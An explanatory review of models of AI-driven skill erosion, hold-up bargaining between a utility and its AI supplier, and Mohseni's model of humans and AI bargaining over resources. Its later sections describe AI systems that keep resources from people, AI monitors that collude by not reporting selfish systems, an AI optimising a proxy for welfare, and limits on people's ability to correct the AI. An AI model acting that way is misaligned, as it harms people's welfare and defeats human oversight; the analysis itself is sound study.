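Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population of workers who can each do a task with AI or without it. Working with AI pays everyone the same amount, b. Working without it pays whatever the worker's own skill, s, is worth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at a rate λ:

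without AI: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)

with AI: ds/dt = −λs

In the model, a worker's skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. From time to time, a worker compares earnings with a randomly chosen colleague, and is more likely to copy the colleague's way of working if it pays better. Workers see what the colleague earns but do not consider what they would earn themselves after switching. An AI user who has lost skill may therefore copy an expert and earn almost nothing at first.

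When everyone starts as an expert, the first person to try AI does better than the rest only if b is above 1, so the threshold for adoption is b = 1. How fast skills fade doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

If everyone relies on AI and has no skill left, a holdout who goes back to working unaided has skill 1 − e^(−λt) after time t. This is close to zero at first, and the holdout may give up at any point. Independent work spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one colleague before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent holding out, is greater than b. If workers reconsider about once a week and skills take about five weeks to adjust, the threshold for return is b = 0.32. At that threshold, holdouts last about two weeks on average, which is too short to become good at the work.

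When b is between 0.32 and 1, either situation can sustain itself. If b is 0.6, experts ignore the AI because they earn 1 without it. Workers who already depend on it keep using it, although they would be better off if they all relearned the job. If skills never faded, both thresholds would be 1 and this trap would not exist.

The threshold for return depends on how fast people relearn and how long they stick with each choice. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. By Lambiotte's approximate formula, it would be about 0.8 if workers stuck with each choice ten times as long. An employer can require this persistence by keeping staff on unaided work through the months when they are still bad at it, so an institution may return more easily than a crowd of individuals would.

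The outcome also depends on whether the remaining experts use AI. Suppose 70% of workers use AI, b is 0.6 and the population's average skill is 0.6. If all the non-users and about 43% of the AI users are experts, Lambiotte's results imply that everyone returns to independent work. If instead a quarter of the non-users and three quarters of the AI users are experts, everyone ends up relying on AI. The outcomes differ because a non-user's skill shows in their earnings, so others copy them, while an AI user's skill is invisible and fading. In this example, a non-user's skill counts about three times as much as an AI user's. An institution that counts its qualified staff without checking who still works without AI could badly misjudge whether it can return to independent work.

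Lambiotte also tests a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. In this version, a few workers try the other method at random, and b rises temporarily from 0.6 to 1.2. When the advantage lasted 15 weeks, the population always returned to independent work. At 16 weeks it stayed with AI in 30% of simulations, and from 17 weeks it did so in all of them, so a supplier could then end the discount and keep its customers. With fewer workers experimenting, the change took about 24 weeks.

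Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the four months are illustrative, not a forecast. The model's workers are identical and never plan ahead, whereas real managers can anticipate a price rise. The trap also shrinks, and can disappear, if AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people do it.

### Would recovery take centuries?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much bleaker conclusion. Their equation for human capability, H, is:

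dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning, and β is the speed of forgetting. The small number ε, normally 0.01, allows for people learning from scratch. Delegation grows when the AI outperforms people and when others are delegating.

In their simulations, average capability falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 85% of expert performance and to 0.16 when it reaches 90%. This result is closer to Lambiotte's than it seems, because in both models a population of experts can persist until AI matches them if there is no random variation. With some randomness, the tipping point falls to about 0.85 in one model and 0.82 in the other.

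The two models differ most over recovery. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to get it back. Their supplement says that going from no capability to half would take about 2,000 units of time, even with all AI removed. Their own equation gives a much smaller number. With D at zero, the time needed to reach a capability of H from nothing is:

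t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01), reaching half of full capability takes about 92 time units. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), the time it would take to reach full capability if learning stayed at its initial speed. In the equation, though, learning speeds up as skill returns. The paper's main text gives recovery times of 28 to 78 units, which match the equation if people start with 1% of full capability.

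The 92 units could be a long or a short time, because the baseline simulation doesn't define the unit and the paper uses three different values for α.

| Value of α | Where the paper uses it | Time from nothing to half capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Estimating how fast people forget, from four studies of skill loss | 4.6 units (sessions, weeks or months) |
| 0.05 | Baseline simulation | 92 units (unit not specified) |
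| 0.013 | Fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries | About 350 units (presumably years) |

Only the last value supports "centuries", and it comes from slow changes in national test scores. None of those countries lost mathematics and then relearned it. Children start with almost no mathematics and learn a good deal of it in ten years because they have teachers and textbooks. Recovery would take centuries only if teachers and textbooks were nearly gone too.

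The shape of the learning curve matters as much as the numbers. Park and colleagues assume people learn slowest when they know least, whereas Lambiotte assumes they learn fastest then. With α at 0.05, people would reach half capability in 14 time units on Lambiotte's curve, compared with 92 on Park and colleagues' curve. Neither paper tests its curve against people who lost a skill and regained it. The accountants regained theirs within about two years, with regulations, old reports and the supplier's experts to learn from. Park and colleagues say the evidence so far supports their rates of skill loss but not the sudden collapse or the failure to recover.

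### When a lost skill costs leverage

People have given up many skills without coming under anyone's control. Few can work out a square root by hand, but this gives calculator companies no power over them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts the thin evidence of deskilling by AI with a much larger body of research on earlier technologies, which suggests the opposite. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues likewise see no harm in losing truly obsolete skills, and worry only about skills that people still need because they remain responsible for the result.

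Park and colleagues explain the calculator by its narrow scope, assuming that it replaces 1% of cognitive tasks and that AI replaces 80%. Scope may well affect how much skill people lose, but it does not determine who gains leverage from the loss. Calculators are cheap, many companies make them, and they keep working whatever the maker wants. People who cannot do arithmetic therefore depend on calculators, but not on anyone who could take them away. Satellite navigation is more worrying because the signals come from a handful of systems run by governments. A ship's crew that can no longer navigate without these signals depends on those governments, even though dozens of companies sell receivers.

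An institution that has lost a skill therefore loses leverage when somebody can withhold the substitute and the institution cannot relearn the skill, or hire people who have it, in time. The accounting firm had enough time, and could even overlook an error for a year. A utility that needed two years to retrain its dispatchers would have given in long before they were ready. This claim applies to institutions and their suppliers, since none of these studies involves an AI system that itself withheld work.

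Having several competing suppliers would solve much of the utility's problem, but only if it still knew enough to choose between them. The accountants had another system to move to, but they could not say what it needed to do. A utility that had lost the same kind of knowledge could not properly test a rival's dispatch software. It would also have to rely on its current supplier's account of the risks of switching, without being able to tell whether the supplier was exaggerating them to keep the contract.

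## How does growing reliance change the terms each side can demand?

A utility that has let its dispatchers go can expect worse terms from its AI supplier when it renews the contract. Analysts can use bargaining theory to estimate how much worse, if they can put a value on what each side would have without a deal.

Suppose AI dispatch is worth $100 million a year to the utility before it pays the supplier, and manual control is worth $70 million. Without a deal, the supplier could earn $20 million a year by putting the same engineers and computers to other work. Both parties are companies, and the AI system has no payoff of its own, unlike in models where a human population bargains with an AI population.

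The utility would pay at most 30, because manual control would be better above that price, and the supplier would accept no less than 20. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal.

### Dividing the gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave a rule for choosing among such deals. Write u₁ and u₂ for what the two parties get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get without one, which is their disagreement point. Nash's solution is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

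(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

The product of the parties' gains is small whenever either party gains little, so the rule avoids lopsided deals. Nash proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the parties leave no possible gain unused, parties in identical positions get the same, ruling out a deal they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome, and neither does changing the units that measure a party's payoff.

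If the parties are dividing money and neither minds risk, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which is the total they gain by making a deal. Without a deal, the utility gets 70 and the supplier gets 20, for a total of 90. With a deal, the total is 100. They split the surplus of 10 equally, so the utility keeps 75 and the supplier gets a price of 25.

Now suppose the utility dismisses its dispatchers, and running the grid without AI is worth only 10. The two companies would have 30 between them without a deal, so the surplus is 70 and each gets 35 of it. The price rises to 55 and the utility keeps 45. The AI does the same work, but the utility now has less than the 70 it had before AI.

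With these figures, the utility keeps 40 plus half its fallback's value, so it drops below its pre-AI baseline of 70 once the fallback is worth less than 60. Better AI could make up for this, but if the fallback is worth 10, the AI would have to be worth 150 instead of 100 to bring the utility back to 70.

A weighted version of the formula allows for unequal bargaining power:

(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

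Here the first party gets a share α of the surplus. If the utility's α is a quarter instead of a half, it gets 72.5 while it has its dispatchers and 27.5 after they leave. Being the weaker bargainer lowers its payoff by 2.5 in the first case and 17.5 in the second, because the surplus is larger when the utility's fallback is worse.

### Where bargaining power comes from

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling that Nash's formula leaves out. In his model, two parties take turns making offers and both lose by waiting. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this model and its successors.

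Suppose one round of delay reduces any payoff to a fraction δ of its value, and call the proposer's share of the surplus x. Someone who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and can expect x then, which is worth δx now. The current proposer must therefore offer δx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ)

If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53%. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches half and half. The other party accepts the first offer, since both can work out what would follow a refusal. The utility could therefore pay 55 without any interruption in service or even a threat of one.

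The parties' relative patience determines their bargaining weights. When rounds of bargaining are very short, a party that loses value from delay three times as fast as the other gets a quarter of the surplus. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution in the limit, whether the parties fear delay or a breakdown in the talks.

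For wage talks during a strike, the survey by Binmore and colleagues sets the disagreement point at what each side gets while the strike lasts. By the same reasoning, manual control counts as 70 only if the dispatchers are still in practice, can take over at once and can keep going throughout the dispute. If the parties mainly fear that something will end the talks, such as a regulator stepping in, the disagreement point is what each would have afterwards.

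### What a rival supplier is worth

Suppose another company offers a dispatch system that would be worth 60 to the utility after switching costs. The utility can get this only by leaving its current supplier for good, so the offer is an outside option. If 60 replaced the fallback of 10 in Nash's formula, the utility would get 70.

In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton criticise this method. In alternating-offers bargaining, an outside option matters only if it beats what the party would get by staying. The utility would get 45 by staying and 60 by leaving, so the supplier has to offer it 60, not the 70 this method gives. The supplier keeps 40, still twice what it would earn elsewhere.

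If the rival would leave the utility only 40, threatening to leave would not get the utility better terms, because the supplier would know that the utility was better off staying at 45. Rebuilding the dispatch team is another outside option. If manual control would again be worth 70, the utility could use this option to get better terms only if rebuilding cost less than the equivalent of 25 a year.

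In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment, this principle predicted the results well compared with the conventional method. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) tested four models of informal agreements, and a version of the same principle predicted best. But the result depends on the procedure. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a variant in which a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer. "This is my final offer" may then be a credible threat, and the model no longer predicts a single outcome.

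Rivals also improve over time. *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies* (McClellan, 2024) models a negotiation in which the other party's outside option keeps changing. When the other party is tempted to leave, the negotiator's best strategy is to promise it a gradually larger share and more time to explore the alternative. This assumes the negotiator can commit to a strategy, which may be hard for a supplier whose power is growing.

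### Investments that pay off with only one partner

Now suppose the utility dismissed its dispatchers to save 10 a year in wages. While the first contract holds the price at 25, the utility keeps 85. At renewal, the two companies have 110 between them with a deal and 30 without one, so the utility gets 50 and the supplier gets 60. Together they are 10 a year better off than if the utility had kept its dispatchers, but the supplier gains 35 and the utility loses 25, which is equal to two and a half years of wage savings.

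Economists call this the hold-up problem. Che and Sákovics write in *The Hold-up Problem* that it arises when a trading partner can take part of the return on an investment specific to the relationship. A utility that foresaw the renewal would keep its dispatchers unless the supplier compensated it. The supplier could afford to, for instance with a long introductory discount, since the dismissals are worth 35 a year to it. A utility that looked only at the first contract would dismiss its dispatchers without asking for compensation.

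In *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), the economist Oliver Williamson distinguishes generic assets, which are useful with many partners, from specific ones, which tie a buyer and a supplier to each other. Before an investment in specific assets, a buyer may have several suppliers competing for its business. Afterwards it deals with one, and their contract cannot settle every term because people cannot foresee everything a complex contract would need to cover. A dispatch contract might fix the price for ten years but leave open who pays when the grid rules change, or how quickly the supplier must correct a fault.

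Williamson was mainly concerned with the haggling and failed negotiations that follow. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore concentrated on an earlier stage, when a party decides not to invest because it expects to lose the return. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009), written for Williamson's Nobel prize, treats the two theories as complementary.

Its main evidence comes from Paul Joskow's studies of coal mines and power plants in the 1980s. Coal is expensive to move, so a plant and the only suitable mine nearby depend heavily on each other. Plants and mines with other partners within reach used short and fairly simple contracts, while those without signed contracts for as long as 50 years or had a single owner. The Academy adds that the owners need not have understood the reasoning, since firms that organised themselves badly may have been less likely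 to survive.

### Who is exposed when a utility installs AI

Both sides make investments specific to the relationship, but probably not at the same time. Early on, the supplier maps the grid, tunes its system to the utility's power plants and gets the regulator's approval. Little of that work is useful elsewhere, so once it is done, a utility that still has its dispatchers can offer a low price. But the underlying AI model is generic, so the supplier can sell it to fifty other utilities.

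The utility's investments build up more slowly. It installs sensors in the supplier's format, rewrites its procedures and stops training dispatchers. Dismissing staff is an unusual investment because it benefits the utility while the relationship lasts but also removes the people it would fall back on if the relationship ended. As these changes accumulate, the utility probably becomes more exposed than the supplier.

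A contract can protect some of these investments better than others. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier theory. Options and payments for breach of contract can protect an investment that raises the investor's own payoff, even if the parties can renegotiate. If the investment mainly benefits the other party, a renegotiable contract may work no better than having no contract. The utility's new procedures raise its own payoff, whereas the supplier's tuning mostly raises the value of the service to the utility. A contract should therefore protect the utility better than the supplier, though only while it lasts.

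Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the purchase of residual rights, meaning the rights a contract does not list. Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, explains that ownership affects bargaining by changing what each side has if talks fail. Suppose the utility owned a copy of its tuned dispatch system and could run it without updates during a dispute, at a value of 60. It would then keep 70 after negotiation even with no dispatchers. It would depend less on the supplier while still relying on AI as much as before.

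The theory generally recommends giving an asset to the party whose investments matter most. Schmitz warns that this advice depends on the details of bargaining, and that a party may even invest more after losing an asset if the alternatives are outside options. Che and Sákovics show in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* that the underinvestment can disappear if the parties are patient and can keep investing until they agree.

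### People and AI agents at the negotiating table

People do not follow these models closely. In a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, a seller could make a costly investment that benefited only the buyer, who would then name the price. A seller who expected the buyer to offer next to nothing should have refused, but the seller invested in 41.5% of pairs. In some pairs, the buyer had an option to purchase at a fixed price but could drop it and offer less. In theory, such an option does not protect the seller, but sellers in these pairs invested 67.2% of the time.

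Hoppe and Schmitz thought the contract had acted as a reference point for what each side felt entitled to. Hart uses the same idea in a later model, where hold-up results from uncertain payoffs rather than from investments that a contract cannot cover.

Yao and colleagues gave a game with the same structure to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, instructing each to maximise profit for the company it represented. Adapting a unit cost the seller $8,000 and raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. No seller adapted the unit when there was no contract or when the option could be renegotiated, but every seller did when the option ruled out a new offer. Buyers told that the seller had already adapted the unit offered at most $1,000 for it. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change how often sellers adapted the unit under any of the three arrangements.

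If companies let AI agents negotiate their renewals, they may therefore lose some of the protection that human ideas of fairness now provide. But each game was played only once, between parties with no reputation to protect. A supplier with fifty utilities watching would have more reason to moderate its demands. The agents also bargained on behalf of companies, so the results do not show what an AI system would demand for itself.

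Offers can also depend on whether the recipient appears to be human or AI, a factor left out of formulas that consider only payoffs. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players facing two opponents offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

In the models, the parties also know what a deal and a dispute are worth. But people tend to overestimate how well they would work without AI, so a utility might think its fallback was worth 40 when the supplier knew it was worth 10. The utility would then expect to keep 60 and the supplier would expect to be paid 55, though there is only 100 to divide. They might fail to agree until the utility learned from a dispute what its fallback was worth.

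Schmitz describes a more general result by Myerson and Satterthwaite. If only the buyer knows what a good is worth to it and only the seller knows its own cost, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee that they trade whenever both would benefit, even if both are perfectly rational.

### Terms that nobody negotiates

Many customers never bargain with their supplier. The supplier announces a price or changes its terms of service, and the customer accepts or leaves. In theory, whoever makes all the offers has all the bargaining power, so the supplier can raise the price until the customer is barely better off than it would be with its best alternative.

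| Utility's position | Keeps after negotiation | Keeps if the supplier sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers still employed | 75 | 70 |
| Dispatchers dismissed, no rival | 45 | 10 |
| Dispatchers dismissed, a rival would leave it 40 | 45 | 40 |
| Dispatchers dismissed, a rival would leave it 60 | 60 | 60 |

When the supplier sets the terms, the surplus is no longer split equally, but the utility's alternatives matter even more. Without a rival, the utility loses 60 by dismissing the dispatchers, compared with 30 under negotiation. A rival that would leave the utility 40 made no difference under negotiation, but now makes it 30 better off.

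The 10 in the table is a limit, and a supplier might well stop short of it. Ertürk (2016), in *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure*, builds on Emerson's theory to model a stronger party that shifts the shared costs of trading onto a weaker one. An AI supplier might do this with new terms that make the utility liable for dispatch errors or require it to test every update itself. In the model, the weaker party resists and leaves sooner as its burden grows, so the stronger party gains less than the weaker one loses. Beyond some point, shifting more costs leaves the stronger party worse off too.

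Habit can weaken a customer's bargaining position even when it still has a good alternative. A utility with working dispatchers should refuse any price above 30, but if it renews its AI contract automatically, it may end up paying 40 or 50. The dispatchers protect it only if someone compares the bill with the cost of going back to them.

A supplier can profit from a customer's loss of its fallback without knowing what that fallback was worth. It can raise each customer's price a little every year and stop when that customer starts looking elsewhere. Utilities without dispatchers would accept more increases than those with them and end up paying more, even if nobody at the supplier or the utility thought of it as bargaining.

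## What happens to people's share if AI needs them less?

The utility without dispatchers ended up worse off than before it had AI because it had come to depend more on its supplier. People might also get worse terms if AI systems came to need them less, even if people had kept all their skills. The two parties here are the human population and the population of AI systems, so most of the argument rests on models and analogies. Where AI is only a tool, the second party is whoever controls it.

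Many people expect humans and AI to stay on good terms because each needs the other. The economics writer Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI became better than people at every task. Smith reasons that computing power will always be limited, so it makes sense to use AI where it produces the most value and leave other work to people. Suppose that in one hour a unit of computing could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human gets the job despite producing a fifth as much value in it, which economists call comparative advantage.

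Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that people's bargaining position depends on the kind of AI that companies build. Workers whom AI can replace lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on those who control the technology, while people who work with AI that adds to their abilities can insist on a share of the value.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate however capable it becomes. In January 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told TIME that AI systems "will be subservient to us" because people set their goals. In a conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compared future systems to research assistants who are smarter than their supervisor and said "we will still be their boss".

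*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines these hopes along with one from the economist Robin Hanson, who would rely on law instead of shared values. He suggests that if people and AI systems all accepted the same law, people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do. Each of these views implies that people can stay well off whatever the AI cares about, but Mohseni argues that this stops being true once AI no longer needs people.

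### People and AI as two bargaining parties

The model has one unit of resources, which could stand for land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is how productive resources are in people's hands, and each extra unit of resources helps people less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, and if s is 5, people reach the baseline with a share of 0.2, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

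The AI has its own goal. It is fully productive only if people get at least a sustaining share, which is the amount that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Six other quantities describe the relationship between the AI and people.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (capability) | How much the AI achieves towards its goal with one unit of resources |
| θ (independence) | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people, from 0 to 1 |
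| γ (cost people can impose) | What the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could achieve |
| δ (cost of conflict to people) | The fraction of their pre-AI baseline that people lose if bargaining fails |
| p (AI bargaining power) | The AI's weight in the bargain, from 0 to 1 |
| α (alignment) | The weight the AI puts on people's payoff instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 |

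The two sides divide the resources by the weighted version of Nash's formula. If they fail to agree, people get (1 − δ) times their baseline, and the AI gets what it could achieve alone with all the resources, minus the losses people impose on it. Such a failure could mean war, but people could also lose out because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Mohseni infers each side's preferences from its behaviour, and the two sides don't have to negotiate in words as long as each affects what the other gets.

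### How much dependence is enough

Suppose α is zero, so the AI gives people resources only in return for their help. It can achieve κθ on its own. If it gives people a share x that is large enough to sustain them, it achieves κ(1 − x). Cooperation is worthwhile for the AI only if:

κ(1 − x) > κθ, so x < 1 − θ

How large a share an AI would give up depends only on the fraction of its output that relies on people. Its capability doesn't affect the share, because a more capable AI gains more from cooperating with people but also achieves more alone, in the same proportion.

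People need a share above the one that restores their baseline, and the AI has to pay at least the sustaining share to get their help. A deal that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if:

θ < 1 − (the larger of the two shares)

When s is 5 and the sustaining share is 0.1, people need 0.2 to reach their baseline. Exchange can keep them at that baseline only while θ is below 0.8, which means the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. At θ = 0.9, the AI would give up at most 0.1, half of what people need.

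People can also hold on to resources by threatening the AI with losses. The AI then accepts any share for people below 1 − θ + γ, where γ is the loss they can inflict as a fraction of what the AI can achieve. If the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), people can reach their baseline only if γ is above 0.2. That gets harder as the AI's capability (κ) grows. If people could destroy 5 units of output, γ would be 0.5 for an AI with κ = 10, but only 0.05 for one with κ = 100. Mohseni does not count an arrangement that rests only on such threats as a mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, because the AI would be better off without people.

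### Needed but worse off

An AI can depend heavily on people and still leave them worse off than they were before AI. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only what it takes to keep them working. With δ = 0.5, people would get about 0.32 if bargaining failed. The sustaining share of 0.1 gives them 0.39, so they are better off accepting it, even though this is below their pre-AI baseline of 0.63. This holds even at θ = 0, when the AI can achieve nothing without them.

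The AI does not need all the bargaining power for this to happen. With the same figures, the formula gives the following limits.

| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share the AI would accept giving | People fall below their baseline once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A better fallback helps people considerably. If they would lose only 20% of their baseline in a conflict, the limit at θ = 0.5 rises from 0.64 to 0.81. If they would lose nothing, they could refuse any bargain that would leave them below the baseline.

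Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 parameter combinations. A deal that left both sides above their baselines existed in 62.3% of them, but with an AI that did not care about people, the two sides reached such a deal in only 36.8%. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

In one illustrative path, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together, along with the harm that conflict would do to people. Exchange stops keeping people above their baseline when θ reaches about 0.34, although a deal that would do so exists until θ reaches 0.67. A forecaster who tracked only whether the AI still needed people would miss the point at which people fell below their baseline.

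### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can impose no cost on it, it leaves them resources only if it cares about them. In the example, restoring their baseline takes a share of 0.2. This costs the AI 0.2κ of its own goal and gives people a payoff of 0.63. Its payoff is a weighted average of the two, so it gains from leaving people that much only if:

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.2κ

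At κ = 10, α must be above about 0.76. At κ = 100, it must be above 0.97, because giving up the same share of resources sets the AI's goal back ten times as much. These lower bounds don't depend on how the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the exact requirements are somewhat higher, about 0.84 and 0.98.

Mohseni warns that such numbers are meaningful only for a particular choice of units. If the same human payoffs were written on a scale ten times as large, the bound at κ = 10 would be 0.24 instead of 0.76, although the AI would behave exactly the same. Nobody could test whether a real system scored above 0.97. But for any fixed choice of units, the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows.

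That claim assumes the AI's goals are what Mohseni calls insatiable. As the AI's capability rises, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people at their baseline would get from it. An AI that wanted only a fixed number of things would not meet this condition. Under this assumption, about 42% of the 16,384 cases needed an α of 0.9 or more, but none did when Mohseni reran them with a goal whose value didn't grow with capability.

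Even a satiable goal might not be enough if people care about being able to correct the AI as well as about consumption. Suppose people put a weight of 0.3 on keeping that control, and full control would let them correct the AI 60% of the time. An AI with all the bargaining power would accept this only if α were at least about 0.67, even if its goal were bounded. If people could correct it 90% of the time, the figure would be 0.75, because more effective oversight makes the AI give up more of its goal. This part of the argument assumes that no gain in consumption would make up for losing control altogether.

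An AI might also care about a measure that only partly tracks people's welfare. It could score well on that measure while people's actual payoff fell, and in bargaining it would behave like an AI with a lower α.

### Which AI systems spread

So far the AI has been a single party, but developers copy, modify and retire systems all the time. Mohseni considers two variants, one that leaves people a share of 0.2, say, and one that leaves them nothing. If variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the second grows faster unless something penalises it. Monitors catch it with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The selfish variant spreads if and only if:

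σq < 0.2

If a selfish variant loses half its resources when caught, monitors have to catch at least 40% of selfish variants. This penalty can be any loss, including a developer retiring the system or customers leaving it.

The result changes if AI systems do the monitoring, since selfish ones will not report each other. Suppose the monitors catch 80% of selfish variants when nearly every system is aligned, and this rate falls in proportion to the share of systems that are aligned. Selfish variants then die out if they make up less than 50% of systems and take over if they make up more. If the initial catch rate is 50% instead of 80%, this tipping point falls to 20%.

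One well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people's share. If several AI systems care about people to different degrees, each would rather let another system support them. The systems that care most give the most, so they grow more slowly and control a shrinking share of total resources. If even one system with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the baseline level or below.

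In the illustrative path, people's average payoff falls below the baseline three quarters of the way along if the mix of variants stays fixed, but less than a third of the way along if selection is fast. The fast-selection result assumes that keeping resources helps a system spread, which doesn't describe today's market well. Developers decide which models to copy, mostly according to what customers will pay for, and the models own nothing. This kind of selection would become a more serious concern if AI systems could use money or computing they controlled to run more copies of themselves.

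### What follows from the model and what it takes for granted

Mohseni proves the limit on exchange, the effect of bargaining power, the lower bound on alignment and the condition for selfish variants to spread. All four results follow from the definitions, and the arithmetic in the simple cases is easy to check. The limit on exchange and the lower bound on alignment do not depend on Nash's formula.

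The model shows what happens if AI becomes independent of people, its bargaining power grows, people have more to lose from a conflict, and the harm they can inflict shrinks relative to what the AI can do. These changes are assumptions, and the model does not show whether or how soon they will occur.

Mohseni acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing, which could keep people useful to AI. Economists have proposed more specific reasons why they might remain useful. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that, because perception and movement are easy for people but take a lot of computation, people could go on doing essential physical work for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power stayed limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on people checking what AI has done and taking responsibility for it. Either would keep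 θ below 1, but it is harder to say whether either would keep it below 0.8, or whatever the real limit turned out to be.

The model also assumes that productivity jumps when people's share reaches the sustaining level, though a real economy would probably decline gradually. Its standard is modest, because people could be above their pre-AI baseline and still receive a tiny part of a far richer economy, which many would consider unfair.

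### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

In the model, comparative advantage means that people add something to what AI can do, so θ is below 1. But that isn't enough to keep them at their baseline. If people add only 5% to the AI's output, it will give up at most 5% of the resources for their help, but in the example they need 20%. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, comparative advantage implies that some human work keeps its value but doesn't determine how well that work will pay.

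Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what work would pay if AI could do every kind of it and computing power kept growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or advancing science. If people specialised in one bottleneck and AI did everything else, AI's output would grow with computing power while people's stayed fixed, so their work would hold the economy back. At some point it would become worthwhile to use computing power for that work too. AI would therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI, and may be the only ones doing some non-essential work, such as hospitality.

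A worker is then worth the computing power that the economy saves by employing them:

wage = (value of a unit of computing) × (computing needed to replace the worker)

Work still done entirely by people pays less than it would cost to have AI do it, since otherwise it would be worth automating. Wages stay positive because computing power is scarce, but labour's share of national income falls towards zero as computing power grows.

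Matching the work of every person with AI could take far more computing than exists today. Restrepo uses estimates of between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second to replace one person. At the low end, replacing eight billion people would take about 8 × 10^24 operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22, so it would have to grow 800-fold just to match them. At the high end, it would have to grow 800,000-fold.

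Smith and Restrepo disagree about what happens to pay after that. Smith argues that AI's time keeps getting more valuable as the economy grows, so people can charge increasingly more for the work AI isn't available to do. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant, so wages stop growing. His extended model, in which AI also does scientific research, fits Smith's view better, because its equations imply that wages rise with technology, though more slowly than output.

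Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before AI, because a representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn the same total wages. This holds only if no inputs besides labour and computing are scarce. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both.

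Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider workers' gains much less certain. They note that the proof compares full automation with no automation, whereas the economy is already partly automated. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid what their work is worth.

Smith also makes an exception for energy. Only AI needs computing power, but people and AI both need energy. If AI's owners could turn energy into computing cheaply enough, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stresses that he had said good jobs were possible, not guaranteed, and he recommends legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use.

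If a zone without AI works as Restrepo describes, people can walk away and lose nothing, so Mohseni's δ is zero. If AI has outbid the zone for energy, δ is positive. The economists and Mohseni therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Much depends on whether people would keep enough land and energy to get by without AI.

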